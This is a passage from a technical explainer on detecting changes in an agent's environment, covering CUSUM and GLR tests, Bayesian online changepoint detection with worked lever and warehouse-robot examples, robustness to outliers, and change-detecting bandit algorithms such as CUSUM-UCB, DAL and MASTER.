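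Lorden also proved that no other detector can do better to first order, using a result about Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Wald's test chooses between two hypotheses by adding log-likelihood ratios until the sum crosses an upper or lower limit. *Beyond boundaries* explains that, for independent observations, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

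For the robot, CUSUM's delay at one false alarm per 10,000 trips is ln(10,000)/0.5 = 9.21/0.5, or about 18 trips. The single-error threshold took about 300 trips at the same false-alarm rate. At one false alarm per million trips, CUSUM's delay rises only to about 28 trips.

The size of the change matters far more. The divergence between two unit-variance bell curves is half the squared difference between their means, so halving the shift in the mean quadruples the delay. The same formula applies to the lever from the earlier sections if the agent knows the lever used to give a reward 90% of the time.

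| Change | Divergence | Delay, one false alarm per 10,000 steps | Delay, one per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, mean 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 28 |
| Bell curve, mean 0 to 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 111 |
| Bell curve, mean 0 to 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,842 | 2,763 |
| Lever, 90% to 70% | 0.154 | 60 | 90 |
| Lever, 90% to 50% | 0.511 | 18 | 27 |
| Lever, 90% to 0% | 2.303 | 4 | 6 |

The last row is easy to check. A failure is ten times as likely from a dead lever as from a working one, and a single success proves that the lever isn't dead. CUSUM therefore just counts consecutive failures here, and four of them bring the odds to 10,000 to 1. A working lever fails four times in a row about once in 11,000 pulls.

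All these delays are first-order approximations, and they can be quite inaccurate at ordinary false-alarm rates. If the robot sets its CUSUM threshold at ln 10,000, it does take about 18 trips to detect the change, but it raises a false alarm only about once in 64,000 trips. Lowering the threshold until false alarms come once in 10,000 trips shortens the delay to about 14 trips. For the half-unit shift, the same correction shortens the delay from 74 trips to about 48.

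The approximation can also be too low. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's Bayesian detector on the shift from 0 to 1, with a hazard rate of 0.01. When the chance of a false alarm was 12%, the average delay was 6.9 steps, while the corresponding first-order formula gives 4.1. When the chance was about 6 in a million, the average delay was 27.6 steps and the formula gives 23.7, a proportionally smaller error.

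Single runs vary even more. The 60-step delay in Xie and colleagues' example of a shift from 0 to 0.1 was unusually short. After such a shift, CUSUM's sum grows by only 0.005 per step on average, so it would normally need a few hundred steps to reach their threshold of 2. In a run plotted by Veeravalli and Banerjee, Shiryaev's detector took about 500 steps to detect a shift of the same size.

The theory also assumes that the new rule lasts. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that the theory's criteria may not suit a temporary change if an alarm after the change has ended is almost as bad as no alarm. If the polish wears off after ten trips, a detector with an average delay of 18 trips will often miss the change.

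Another assumption is that observations are independent, but an agent's seldom are, because each state depends on the one before. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe an extension by Tze Leung Lai that replaces f₀ and f₁ with the probabilities of each observation given all the earlier ones. Under some conditions, the delay is still ln γ divided by the average evidence per step. An agent could take the old probabilities from its world model, but it would still need the probabilities under a new rule it has never seen.

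### When the agent doesn't know the new rule

A CUSUM detector designed for the wrong change can be slow. The detector designed for a dead lever signals a change after four failures in a row. It takes 30 pulls on average to detect a drop to a 50% success rate, compared with about 18 for a CUSUM designed for that drop.

The generalized likelihood ratio test, or GLR test, estimates the new rule from the data. For every possible starting point, it finds the new distribution that best fits the observations since then, and it compares that fit with the old distribution. It raises an alarm when the best of these comparisons passes a threshold. For bell curves with a known old mean μ₀ and variance σ², the statistic at step n is the largest value, over all starting points k, of

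(n − k + 1) × (average of xₖ to xₙ − μ₀)² / 2σ².

After the robot's ten trips, the best starting point is trip 6. Trips 6 to 10 average 1.26, so the statistic is 5 × 1.26²/2, or about 3.97. This is slightly more than CUSUM's 3.8 because the GLR test uses the best-fitting new mean instead of the true value of 1. Choosing the mean this way also lets the test fit chance patterns in unchanged data, so it needs a higher threshold.

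If the agent doesn't know the old mean either, it must compare two averages that it has estimated. The statistic is then the largest value, over all ways of splitting the n observations into the first k and the rest, of

[k(n − k)/n] × (average before the split − average after it)² / 2σ².

The best split of the robot's trips is again after trip 5, but the statistic falls to 1.51. The first five trips average 0.16, but five trips are too few for the robot to be confident that the true average was much lower than 1.26.

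Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, for a broad class of distributions, the GLR test with a known old distribution has the same first-order delay as a CUSUM test designed for the new one, whatever the size of the change. But the GLR test takes more computation because it has no recursion like CUSUM's. The agent must keep its past observations and re-examine every possible starting point for the change at each step, or limit the search to a recent window. The agent can instead run a CUSUM test designed for the least favourable change it might face. This keeps the recursion and, at moderate false-alarm rates, can detect some sizes of change significantly sooner than the GLR test.

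An agent may care more about meeting a deadline than about its false-alarm rate. For this reason, Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, reversed the usual problem by fixing the detection delay required for a given new distribution and trying to make false alarms as rare as possible.

### Guarantees over a limited time

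The average delay can be short even when a few delays are very long. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, use a stricter measure, designed for analysing regret in bandits. The probability of any false alarm during the agent's T observations must be at most δF. The latency is the smallest d for which the probability of a delay of d or more steps is at most δD, wherever the change falls within a permitted range. If δD is 1%, the agent detects the change in fewer than d steps at least 99% of the time.

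A fixed threshold would eventually produce a false alarm even if the environment never changed. Huang and Veeravalli therefore let the threshold rise roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so that the total probability of a false alarm never exceeds δF. The agent doesn't need to know T in advance.

Their first theorem covers an agent that knows the old distribution but not the new one. They assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme values are no more common than under a bell curve of variance σ². (Errors that follow no known distribution need other methods.) If the mean shifts by Δ, the GLR test meets both requirements with a latency of

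d = (2σ²/Δ²) × (√β + √ln(2/δD))²,

rounded up, where β is the test's threshold at step T. With unit variance, a shift of 1, a horizon of 10,000 steps and both probabilities set at 1%, β is about 37 and the latency is 141 steps. A horizon ten times as long raises it only to 154. These numbers are far above the 18 steps given earlier, partly because they cover nearly all delays instead of the average, and partly because they are upper bounds.

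The second theorem covers an agent that knows neither distribution, which is the usual situation in a bandit. Its threshold is about twice as high, at about 74 in the same example. The agent also needs a period of at least m steps before the change in which to learn what normal looks like, and the theorem requires m to be at least 8σ²β/Δ². In the example this is 596 steps. The guaranteed latency is then

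d = 8σ²mβ / (Δ²m − 8σ²β),

except for extreme choices of the two probabilities, where a second term takes over. With 700 earlier observations, the formula gives a latency of about 4,000 steps. With 1,200 it gives about 1,180, and with 9,000 about 640. No amount of earlier data can reduce it below 596. If the environment changes within the first few hundred steps, the theorem guarantees nothing.

Huang and Veeravalli also simulated the shift from 0 to 1 in 200,000 trials with several change-points. They compared a CUSUM test given both the old and new distributions, a GLR test given only the old one, and a GLR test given neither. To save computation, the GLR tests considered only about the last 700 steps as possible change-points. Withholding the new distribution increased the latency, and withholding the old one as well increased it by a larger additional amount. All the latencies grew roughly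 with the logarithm of the horizon, as the theorems predict. The second theorem's bound was much looser than the first's, and they suggest it might be possible to tighten it.

In the simulation, most of the extra latency from not knowing the old distribution probably comes from the caution built into the threshold, which is twice as high as when the agent knows that distribution. The agents had 9,000 observations from before the change when the horizon was 10,000. That is enough to estimate the old mean so well that, in the first 150 steps after a change, the statistic grows almost as fast as if the agent knew it. With a lower threshold, the agent might detect the change much sooner, but the proof would no longer apply.

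## How does a Bayesian agent track the time since the last change?

CUSUM and the GLR test use only the starting point with the strongest evidence for a change. A Bayesian agent can instead give every possible starting point a probability. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, and Fearnhead and Liu, in *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems*, independently worked out how to update these probabilities with each new observation.

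Both methods track the run length, the number of steps since the last change-point. If the agent knew the run length, it could ignore all data from before the change-point and learn from the rest as if the environment were fixed. Since it doesn't, it works out how probable each possible run length is and what it would believe if that run length were correct.

The agent also has to assume a hazard rate h, the probability that a change happens at the next step. A constant hazard rate of 0.01 means changes come 100 steps apart on average. The rate can instead depend on the run length. If cleaners polish the warehouse floor about every 50 trips, the hazard is close to zero just after a polish and rises as the 50th trip approaches. Agudelo-España, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points*, point out that with a constant hazard rate, past observations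 provide no information about when the next change will come.

### Updating the run lengths

Adams and MacKay assume that each change draws a new rule from the agent's prior, so data from before the change are no guide to it. After each observation, the agent takes these steps:

1. For every possible run length r, it computes the predictive probability of the new observation, using only the prior and the last r observations before it.
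2. It lets each run continue. It multiplies the probability of r by the predictive probability and by 1 − h, and moves the result to run length r + 1.
3. It allows for a change. It multiplies the probability of each r by the predictive probability and by h, adds up the results, and gives the total to run length 0.
4. It divides all these numbers by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
5. It adds the new observation to the record of every continuing run. For the lever, this means raising a count of successes or failures by one. Run length 0 starts with the prior alone.

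This is a message-passing algorithm, because each run length r passes its probability to r + 1 and 0. Tracking run lengths takes much less computation than tracking every possible history of changes, because the number of histories doubles at every step while the number of run lengths rises by only one.

### Five failures in a row

Suppose the lever that paid out 18 times in 20 pulls now fails five times in a row. To keep the calculation short, assume the agent is sure that the lever did not change during the first 20 pulls. With a uniform prior, its belief about the payout rate is then Beta(19,3). If nothing has changed since, the probability of five failures is

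(3/22) × (4/23) × (5/24) × (6/25) × (7/26) ≈ 0.00032.

The fractions increase because each failure lowers the agent's estimate of the payout rate. If the lever was reset just before the first failure, the probability is

(1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × (4/5) × (5/6) = 1/6.

The failures are therefore about 522 times as probable after a reset as they are with no change. With a hazard rate of 0.01, the odds of a reset at that particular moment were 1 to 99 before the agent saw any failures. Multiplying those odds by 522 gives about 5 to 1 in favour of that reset over no change.

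The lever might also have changed later, between two of the failures. The full calculation includes these possibilities:

| Failures so far | No change | Last reset just before the first failure | Last reset later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 3.6% | – |
| 2 | 85.3% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 61.1% | 31.2% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 32.1% | 54.6% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 70.0% | 16.7% |

These numbers depend heavily on the hazard rate:

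| Hazard rate | Odds of a reset just before the first failure, against no change | Probability of any reset during the five failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.3 to 1 | 86.7% |
| 0.001 | 1 to 1.9 | 38.8% |
| 0.0001 | 1 to 19 | 6.0% |

After the five failures, a lever that changes about once in 523 pulls is as likely to have changed as not. Two agents that saw the same failures could reasonably disagree about whether the lever had changed if they had different experience of how often levers change.

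An agent can use the distribution over run lengths without deciding whether a change happened. With a hazard rate of 0.01, averaging over all the run lengths gives the next pull about a 23% chance of success, compared with 70% if the agent ruled out change and 14% if it were certain of a reset before the first failure. If another lever succeeds more often than 23% of the time, the agent already has a good reason to switch.

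### Turning the distribution into an alarm

Some decisions do require a definite answer, such as whether to delete old data or call a technician. With a constant hazard rate, an agent can't use the probability of run length 0 to decide when to raise an alarm, because that probability always equals the hazard rate. Steps 2 and 3 multiply by the same predictive probabilities, which cancel in step 4. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) notes this property of the published algorithm. Run length 0 means that the change came after the latest observation, so that observation can't be evidence for the change. The evidence first appears one step later, at run length 1. The detector in that benchmark instead used the combined probability of run lengths up to 5.

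Combining run lengths also helps when the exact time of a change is unclear. Wendelberger, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers*, point out that several neighbouring run lengths then share the probability, and none may reach the threshold. They add up the probabilities in a short window and then report the most probable change-point within it. In the lever example, with a threshold of 80%, an agent that looked at each run length separately would raise no alarm after five failures, because the best candidate has only 70%, but the candidates together have 87%.

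If an agent raises an alarm when the probability of a change reaches 90%, at most 10% of its alarms will be false, but this is guaranteed only if its assumptions are right. The 90% threshold also doesn't determine how often false alarms occur. In *Bagel*, Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026) set the threshold by simulation instead, generating sequences of 2,000 observations with no change and choosing the threshold at which 5% of the sequences raised an alarm. Their detector considers at most one change. With a uniform prior over the time of that change, its statistic resembles that of the Shiryaev-Roberts detector. They also show that with this kind of calibration, the assumed overall probability of a change doesn't matter, because a different value would only lead to a different threshold.

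### Integrating or starting again

Liakoni and colleagues rewrote the exact Bayesian update in a form that shows what surprise contributes to it. Let π be the agent's current belief about the rule, described by θ, and let π₀ be its prior. Before the next observation, the rule has stayed the same with probability 1 − h and is new with probability h, so the agent's belief is

(1 − h) π(θ) + h π₀(θ).

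When the agent observes y, Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability of y under each θ. The result has two parts. One is the belief the agent would reach by integrating y with everything it already knew. Its weight is proportional to (1 − h) × p(y; π), where p(y; π) is the probability of y under the current belief. The other is the belief it would reach by resetting to the prior and learning from y alone, with a weight proportional to h × p(y; π₀). The share of the reset belief is therefore

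γ = h p(y; π₀) / [h p(y; π₀) + (1 − h) p(y; π)].

Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − h) p(y; π) gives

γ = mS / (1 + mS),

where m = h/(1 − h) and S is the Bayes factor surprise, p(y; π₀)/p(y; π). The new belief is exactly

(1 − γ) × integrated belief + γ × reset belief.

After the lever's first failure, S is 3.67 and m is 1/99, so γ is about 0.036. The agent's new belief is a mixture of Beta(19,4), which includes all 21 pulls and has a weight of 96.4%, and Beta(1,2), which includes only the last pull and has a weight of 3.6%. If the hazard rate were 0.1, the weight on Beta(1,2) after the same failure would have been 29%.

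The weight γ is the probability that a change came just before the latest observation. Over the five failures, γ falls from 3.6% to 0.8%, while the probability that the lever has changed at some point rises from 3.6% to 86.7%. By the fifth failure, the agent already believes the lever is probably broken, so it expects another failure. Its Bayes factor surprise is then 0.77, which is slight evidence against another reset. An agent that looked only for a single high value of γ would miss this change.

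### Working with limited memory

Exact inference takes more computation per step the longer the agent runs. After t observations there are about t run lengths to update, so the total work grows with the square of t. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding run lengths in the tail of the distribution once their total probability falls below a threshold such as 0.0001. The average work per step then depends on how long runs usually last, although the work per step can still grow without limit in the worst case.

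To stop the list of run lengths from growing, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget*, fix its size and drop the least probable run length whenever a new one arrives. They report stable performance with as few as 10 entries. Fearnhead and Liu use random resampling, which makes the total work grow in proportion to the number of observations but introduces small errors.

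Dropping the least probable candidate can discard the right one. Yang and colleagues give an example with a change at step 1,500 and a budget of 50. By step 2,000, the list was missing some starting points that had a high probability under exact inference, because they had looked unlikely earlier. Their method, Bagel, merges neighbouring starting points instead. It gives priority to pairs whose merger involves little probability and which imply similar beliefs about the new rule.

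In simulations of 1,000 observations with a jump in the mean, pruning to 50 candidates misplaced the change by about 104 steps on average compared with the exact distribution, while merging misplaced it by about 2. When the trend changed slope without a jump, pruning was off by 432 steps and merging by 1. These errors matter because a learning agent uses the estimated change-point to decide which data to stop trusting. Bagel assumes at most one change, so an agent would have to restart it after each alarm.

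Liakoni and colleagues derived three approximate algorithms from their formula:

- *Message passing with N particles* keeps the N most probable run lengths, much as Wang and colleagues do.
- *Particle filtering* keeps N guesses about the history of changes. After each observation, each guess adds a change at random, with a probability given by its own γ.
- *Variational SMiLe* keeps a single belief. It averages the logarithms of the integrated and reset beliefs, so the result stays in the same family of distributions.

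Variational SMiLe shrinks the lever's old counts slightly towards the prior before adding the new failure. With γ at 0.036, Beta(19,3) becomes Beta(18.36, 3.93), where ordinary learning would give Beta(19,4). A more surprising observation would shrink the old counts further. The method takes little computation, but only simulations support the claim that its belief stays close to the exact one.

The researchers tested these algorithms on two tasks. In one, the agent estimated the mean of noisy numbers, and each change drew a new mean from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.1 and 5, and the probability of a change ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 per step. In the other, the agent estimated how often each of five outcomes occurred. The researchers scored each algorithm by how much its mean squared error exceeded that of exact inference.

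With 20 particles, particle filtering came close to exact inference throughout the first task. Its largest excess error was 0.033, compared with 0.061 for Fearnhead and Liu's resampling method, also with 20 particles. Message passing came closest to exact inference when there was little noise, but did much worse when noise was heavy and changes were rare. On the second task, Fearnhead and Liu's method did best, with a largest excess error of 0.00008, compared with 0.0048 for particle filtering. Variational SMiLe was the best overall of the methods that keep only one belief. A simple average that forgets at a constant rate could not both adapt quickly after a change and be accurate later.

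No approximation performed best in every environment, and the best choice depends on how noisy the environment is and how much memory the agent has. The comparison also favoured methods that rely on a hazard rate, because the researchers either gave them the true rate or tuned them for each environment beforehand.

### When the assumptions are wrong

Liakoni and colleagues also tested what happens when an algorithm assumes the wrong hazard rate. When noise was low and the algorithms were tuned for one change in 250 steps, all of them made much larger errors if changes came more often. With heavy noise, the same mismatch did much less harm to exact inference, particle filtering and variational SMiLe.

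An agent can learn the hazard rate instead of assuming it. *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2010) adds a level to the model so that the agent infers the rate from the data along with the change-points. This helps little at first, because an agent that has met only one or two changes has little evidence of how often they happen.

Methods that replace the run-length distribution with running averages depend on the hazard rate too. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* studies a single average that moves towards each new observation by a fixed fraction of the prediction error. The best fraction usually rises with the hazard rate, but it falls to near zero when changes come at almost every step, because the best prediction is then the average over many runs.

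The prior for what follows a change can cause even more trouble. Wang and colleagues ran the method with default settings on 21,600 minutes of firewall traffic, and it declared 1,280 changes. When they set the prior's mean and spread from the first few observations, the count fell to 86. Nobody had labelled the true changes in this traffic, so the counts don't show how many of the 86 were real. Still, a prior that fits the data badly distorts the comparison between an old run and a new one, even if the hazard rate is right.

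### Outliers that look like changes

Suppose someone leaves a trolley in the aisle, and one of the warehouse robot's trips is ten standard deviations slower than usual. The robot assumes that trip times follow a bell curve and that a change typically shifts the average by up to about five standard deviations. The slow trip is then more than 10²⁰ times as probable after a change as before it, so the robot concludes that the floor has changed, whatever reasonable hazard rate it uses. When the next trip is normal, it concludes that the floor has changed again. By then the old run is so improbable that the robot has in effect forgotten everything it learned before the trolley.

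*Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which one outlier produces two false change-points, one just before it and one just after. To address this, it replaces the bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution, which makes an extreme value less improbable under the old rule. But the first observations after a real, large change then also provide weaker evidence of that change.

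Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, change how the agent learns within each run. Their update gives extreme observations less weight and limits how far any single one can shift the agent's belief. They tested it on ten simulated series of 600 observations, each with six changes and 2% outliers. Of the changes their method declared, 91% were real, compared with 60% for the standard method. It also detected 88% of the true changes, compared with 83%. Its average delay was 1.6 steps, compared with 1.05 for the standard method, a small difference given how much the delays varied.

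The robust method also did not flag a brief stock-market plunge in April 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. The standard method flagged three changes that day. But in all these experiments, Altamirano and colleagues set one of the robust method's parameters using the complete data set, which an agent acting in real time would not have. They report that the results were not very sensitive to this choice.

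Wendelberger and colleagues instead check for outliers only when the ordinary method indicates a possible change. The agent tests whether treating one recent observation as an outlier would explain the data better. If that observation has more than a 90% probability of being an outlier, the agent deletes it and restores the beliefs it would have had without it. In simulations with one outlier per series, the ordinary method made about one false detection per series, while the version with the check made between 0.02 and 0.32. The detection delay hardly changed, at three to five observations. An earlier robust method took 20 to 34 observations in the settings where they tested it.

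In satellite measurements of 114 places in Myanmar where forest had been cleared, the check reduced false detections from 0.65 to 0.32 per place, but the share of real clearings that the method found also fell, from 95% to 87%. Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, because an extreme latest observation could be either an outlier or the start of a lasting change, and only later observations can show which.

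Waiting for one more observation is not enough if the disturbance lasts several steps, such as when the trolley blocks the aisle for ten trips. *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (2025) adds temporary disturbances to the model as a separate possibility from lasting changes. This requires more computation, which grows with the square of the length of time the method searches. *Inferring Soil Drydown Behaviour with Adaptive Bayesian Online Changepoint Analysis* (2025) describes a simpler option, a minimum length for each run, which can reflect what is physically possible. If the robot knows that a new floor surface always lasts at least 20 trips, it can rule out a ten-trip run as a change of surface, but it must then wait 20 trips to confirm a real one.

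## How can an agent notice that an option it rarely tries has changed?

An agent that picks one option at a time learns only about the option it picks, so its detectors receive no evidence of a change in any other option.

The bandit is the simplest problem of this kind. On each of T rounds, the agent pulls one of K arms and sees that arm's reward, which here always lies between 0 and 1. Its regret is the reward it loses by not always pulling the best arm of the moment:

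regret = expected sum over all rounds of (average reward of the best arm now − average reward of the arm pulled).

If the best arm changes and the agent doesn't notice, its regret grows by the same amount every round.

### Why good learners miss changes

Suppose an agent can pull a left lever that pays out 90% of the time or a right lever that pays out 10% of the time. A standard bandit algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", pulls the lever with the highest score, which is the lever's average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2017) analyses a version in which the bonus is √(ln n / N), where n is the number of rounds so far and N is the number of times the agent has pulled that lever.

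After 10,000 rounds, this agent has pulled the right lever about 13 times. It pulls that lever only about four more times over the next 90,000 rounds. If the right lever starts giving a reward every time, the agent may keep pulling the left lever for thousands of rounds. During those rounds, the left lever will still give a reward 90% of the time, as the agent expects.

Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* that learning well causes this problem. An algorithm keeps its regret low in a fixed environment by rarely trying poor arms, so it has few chances to detect when one improves.

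The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent tries every option on a schedule, regardless of what it currently believes about each one. Detection can still be slow. If a detector needs 20 samples from the changed option and the agent tries that option once every 100 rounds, detection takes about 2,000 rounds.

### How much exploration is worth paying for?

Suppose the agent spends a fraction a of its T rounds checking a neglected arm. Each check costs at most 1 in lost reward, so all the checks together cost at most aT. If a detector needs d samples, it takes about d/a rounds to notice a change. With M changes, the delays cost at most about Md/a, so the total is

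aT + Md/a.

The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, at a = √(Md/T), which gives 2√(MdT). With 100,000 rounds, 10 changes and 20 samples per detection, the best fraction is about 4.5% and the total is about 8,900. If the agent checked 1% of the time, exploration would add 1,000 to the total and delays would add 20,000. At 20%, exploration would add 20,000 and delays 1,000. If the agent must divide its checks equally among K arms, each delay becomes K times longer and the best total rises to 2√(MKdT).

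No algorithm can do much better than this in the worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a bandit with K arms and at most M changes on which its regret is at least

(σ/27) × √((K − 1)T(M + 1)),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. With σ = 1 and two arms, this is only about 39 in the example above, so the two results agree on how regret grows but are far apart in size. Their proof also covers an agent that knows exactly when the changes happen, since it must still find the new best arm after each one. Detection adds little to the growth rate because the number of samples it needs grows only with the logarithm of T.

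### Early change-detecting bandits

In *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, Mellor and Shapiro (2013) relied on the agent's growing uncertainty to make it explore. In ordinary Thompson sampling, the agent draws a random payout rate for each lever from its current belief and pulls the lever with the highest draw. Mellor and Shapiro's agent first draws a run length, the time since the last change, from its distribution over run lengths. It then draws the payout rates using only the data since that change.

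In one version, each lever changes independently. While the agent leaves a lever alone, the probability that it has changed keeps rising, so the agent's belief about it drifts back towards the prior. Suppose a lever failed 18 times in 20 pulls and the agent then ignored it for 100 rounds. With a hazard rate of 0.01 and a uniform prior, there is now a 63% chance that the lever has changed, and a 6% chance that a success rate drawn from the agent's belief about it exceeds 0.9. An agent whose other lever succeeds 90% of the time would therefore try the ignored lever about once in 16 rounds.

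In another version, all levers change together, so unexpected results from the lever in use also suggest that the neglected ones have changed. Mellor and Shapiro's algorithms beat the others they tested on two real-world data sets, one of clicks on news articles and one of currency prices. But the researchers gave no upper limit on regret, and how often the agent explored depended on the hazard rate it assumed or learned.

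Liu and colleagues proved such a limit for CUSUM-UCB, which runs a separate CUSUM detector on every arm. The agent pulls a random arm with probability α and otherwise follows UCB. Each detector estimates its arm's old average from the first few rewards, then keeps one sum for increases and another for decreases. For example, with an estimated average of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.1, each success adds 0.8 to the sum for increases and each failure subtracts 0.2. After an alarm, the agent forgets its data on that arm.

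The expected number of times the agent pulls arm i when it is not the best is at most

(M + F) × (4 ln T/Δ² + π²/3) + π²/3 + MD + αT/K,

where F is the expected number of false alarms, D is the average detection delay and Δ is the smallest gap between arm i and the best arm. The first term is the cost of relearning after changes and false alarms, MD is the cost of delays, and αT/K is the cost of exploration. The agent needs to know the number of changes to choose α well, and it must also know a minimum size for them.

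*Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) introduced M-UCB, which uses a simpler detector. As *Diminishing Exploration* (2024) describes it, the detector splits an arm's last w rewards into two halves and raises an alarm if their totals differ by more than a threshold. The detector doesn't need an estimate of the old average, but choosing the best settings still requires knowledge of the changes.

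GLR-klUCB (Besson and colleagues, 2022) applies the GLR test to each arm and doesn't need to know the number of changes. AdSwitch (2019) doesn't need this either, but Huang and colleagues report that it requires much more computation and did worse in experiments than algorithms that ignore change.

An agent that doesn't know how many changes to expect can't calculate the best fraction a. In *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits*, Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) solve this by having the agent explore often after an alarm and then less and less. The gap between rounds of exploration grows with the square root of the time since the last alarm. With two arms and their exploration parameter set to 1, the gap is about 21 rounds when 100 rounds have passed and about 201 rounds when 10,000 have passed. If changes are frequent and the agent detects them, it keeps returning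 to the early part of the schedule, where it explores most often.

In a "restless" bandit, each arm has its own state, which keeps changing even when the agent isn't pulling that arm. An arm's reward can therefore rise and fall while the rules governing the arm stay the same, and a detector may mistake this for a change in those rules.

### Separating the detector from the learner

Most of these algorithms pair one particular learner with one particular detector, and each pair needs its own proof. Huang and colleagues showed that an agent can combine any learner that does well in a fixed environment with any detector that is accurate enough, provided that the learner never uses the forced samples. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, extended the approach to many other kinds of bandit. Their framework, DAL, works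 as follows:

1. The agent plays each of a small set of test actions once.
2. It adds each result to a separate history for that action and runs a detector on the history. The detector can be a GLR test or a version of Shiryaev-Roberts.
3. It then runs the ordinary learner for a long stretch before testing again.
4. If any history triggers an alarm, the agent erases all its histories, restarts the learner from nothing and tests slightly more often from then on.

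The set of actions an agent tests for changes can be much smaller than the full set. Suppose there are 100 actions whose rewards are all weighted sums of the same 10 unknown numbers. Testing ten suitably chosen actions is enough, because any change that affects the 100 rewards must alter the reward of at least one of those ten actions.

The proof divides the regret into parts. In a bandit without extra context, with N changes and n test actions, the regret is at most

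failures + Δ × (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_N) + Δ × [αT + (N + 1)n] + (N + 1) × R(T/(N + 1)).

Here Δ is the most the agent can lose on one round, ℓₖ is the longest delay that the proof allows for change k, α is the highest testing frequency, and R(x) is the learner's maximum expected regret over x rounds in a fixed environment. The "failures" term covers false alarms and late detections. The last term is the regret from learning from scratch N + 1 times. If R(x) grows as √x, this term grows as √((N + 1)T), which matches the lower bound's growth in T and the number of changes.

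The guarantee requires every change to shift the average of at least one history by a detectable amount. Changes must also be far enough apart for the detector to collect all the samples it needs. This second condition is very restrictive. With ten test actions and a horizon of 50,000 rounds, the theorem's formula puts sets of tests about 166,000 rounds apart, which is longer than the horizon itself. Even if the detector needed only ten samples before a change, the condition could not hold for any horizon shorter than about 700 million rounds.

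DAL still did well in experiments that did not enforce this condition. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested it on eleven synthetic benchmarks, each lasting 50,000 rounds, with an average of about 9, 76 or 660 changes. It consistently had lower regret than the other algorithms tested, although the difference was smaller when changes were frequent. On nine real-world data sets, including advertising clicks, share prices and medical trials, it was the best or close to it.

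These results are only weak evidence about forced exploration, however. The detectors also used the rewards from the learner's own choices, and because the tests were so far apart, most alarms must have come from those rewards. In most of the synthetic benchmarks, each change affected nearly all the actions at once, including the one the agent was using. A change is harder to detect when a single neglected action improves and everything else stays the same.

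A separate experiment came closer to testing exploration, because its detectors used only data from the test actions. The agent must have tested more often than the theorem's formula prescribes, or the detectors would have had almost no data. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared testing in a fixed order with a rule that favours actions whose histories already show some evidence of change. Over a million rounds, this rule cut the average delay for detected changes from 7,482 rounds to 3,288 and reduced regret by 13%. Over 50,000 rounds, regret was about the same under both methods, and the rule raised the number of detected changes from 5.1 to 6.3 out of 9.3, which still left about a third undetected.

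### The rise and fall of MASTER

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, introduced MASTER, an algorithm that adapts a learner designed for a fixed environment to a changing one, without needing the number or size of the changes in advance. They claimed that its regret grows no faster than the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where L is the number of changes plus one and Δ is the total size of the changes. These rates are the best possible even for an algorithm given L and Δ. An earlier algorithm had achieved √(LT) for ordinary bandits, but MASTER also covered problems with many states.

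MASTER randomly schedules copies of the learner that last 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and in each round it follows the shortest copy scheduled. Short copies are meant to find large changes quickly, while longer copies find smaller ones. Each copy produces optimistic estimates of the best average reward available. MASTER restarts if either of two tests detects a change. The first is whether a copy's average reward is well above the lowest recent estimate, which suggests that some option has improved. The second is whether recent rewards have fallen well short of the estimates.

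Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) showed in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that these tests cannot work at ordinary horizons. Both compare averages of numbers between 0 and 1, so neither result can exceed 1. But over a million rounds, the thresholds are at least about 15.6 for one test and 5.2 for the other. The stricter test cannot raise an alarm at horizons below 1.24 billion rounds and, by the same reasoning, the other cannot below about 80 million. With the settings Wei and Luo proposed for bandits, a problem with two arms would require at least 143 billion rounds. At shorter horizons, MASTER only restarts at random.

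The regret guarantee has the same problem. Once Gerogiannis and colleagues included the constants and logarithms, the bound was at least

24(log₂ T + 1) × ln T × √T × (1 + 15 ln T).

This is larger than T until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴. Regret can never exceed T when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is trivial at every shorter horizon. The bound could still grow at the right rate, which is what Wei and Luo claimed.

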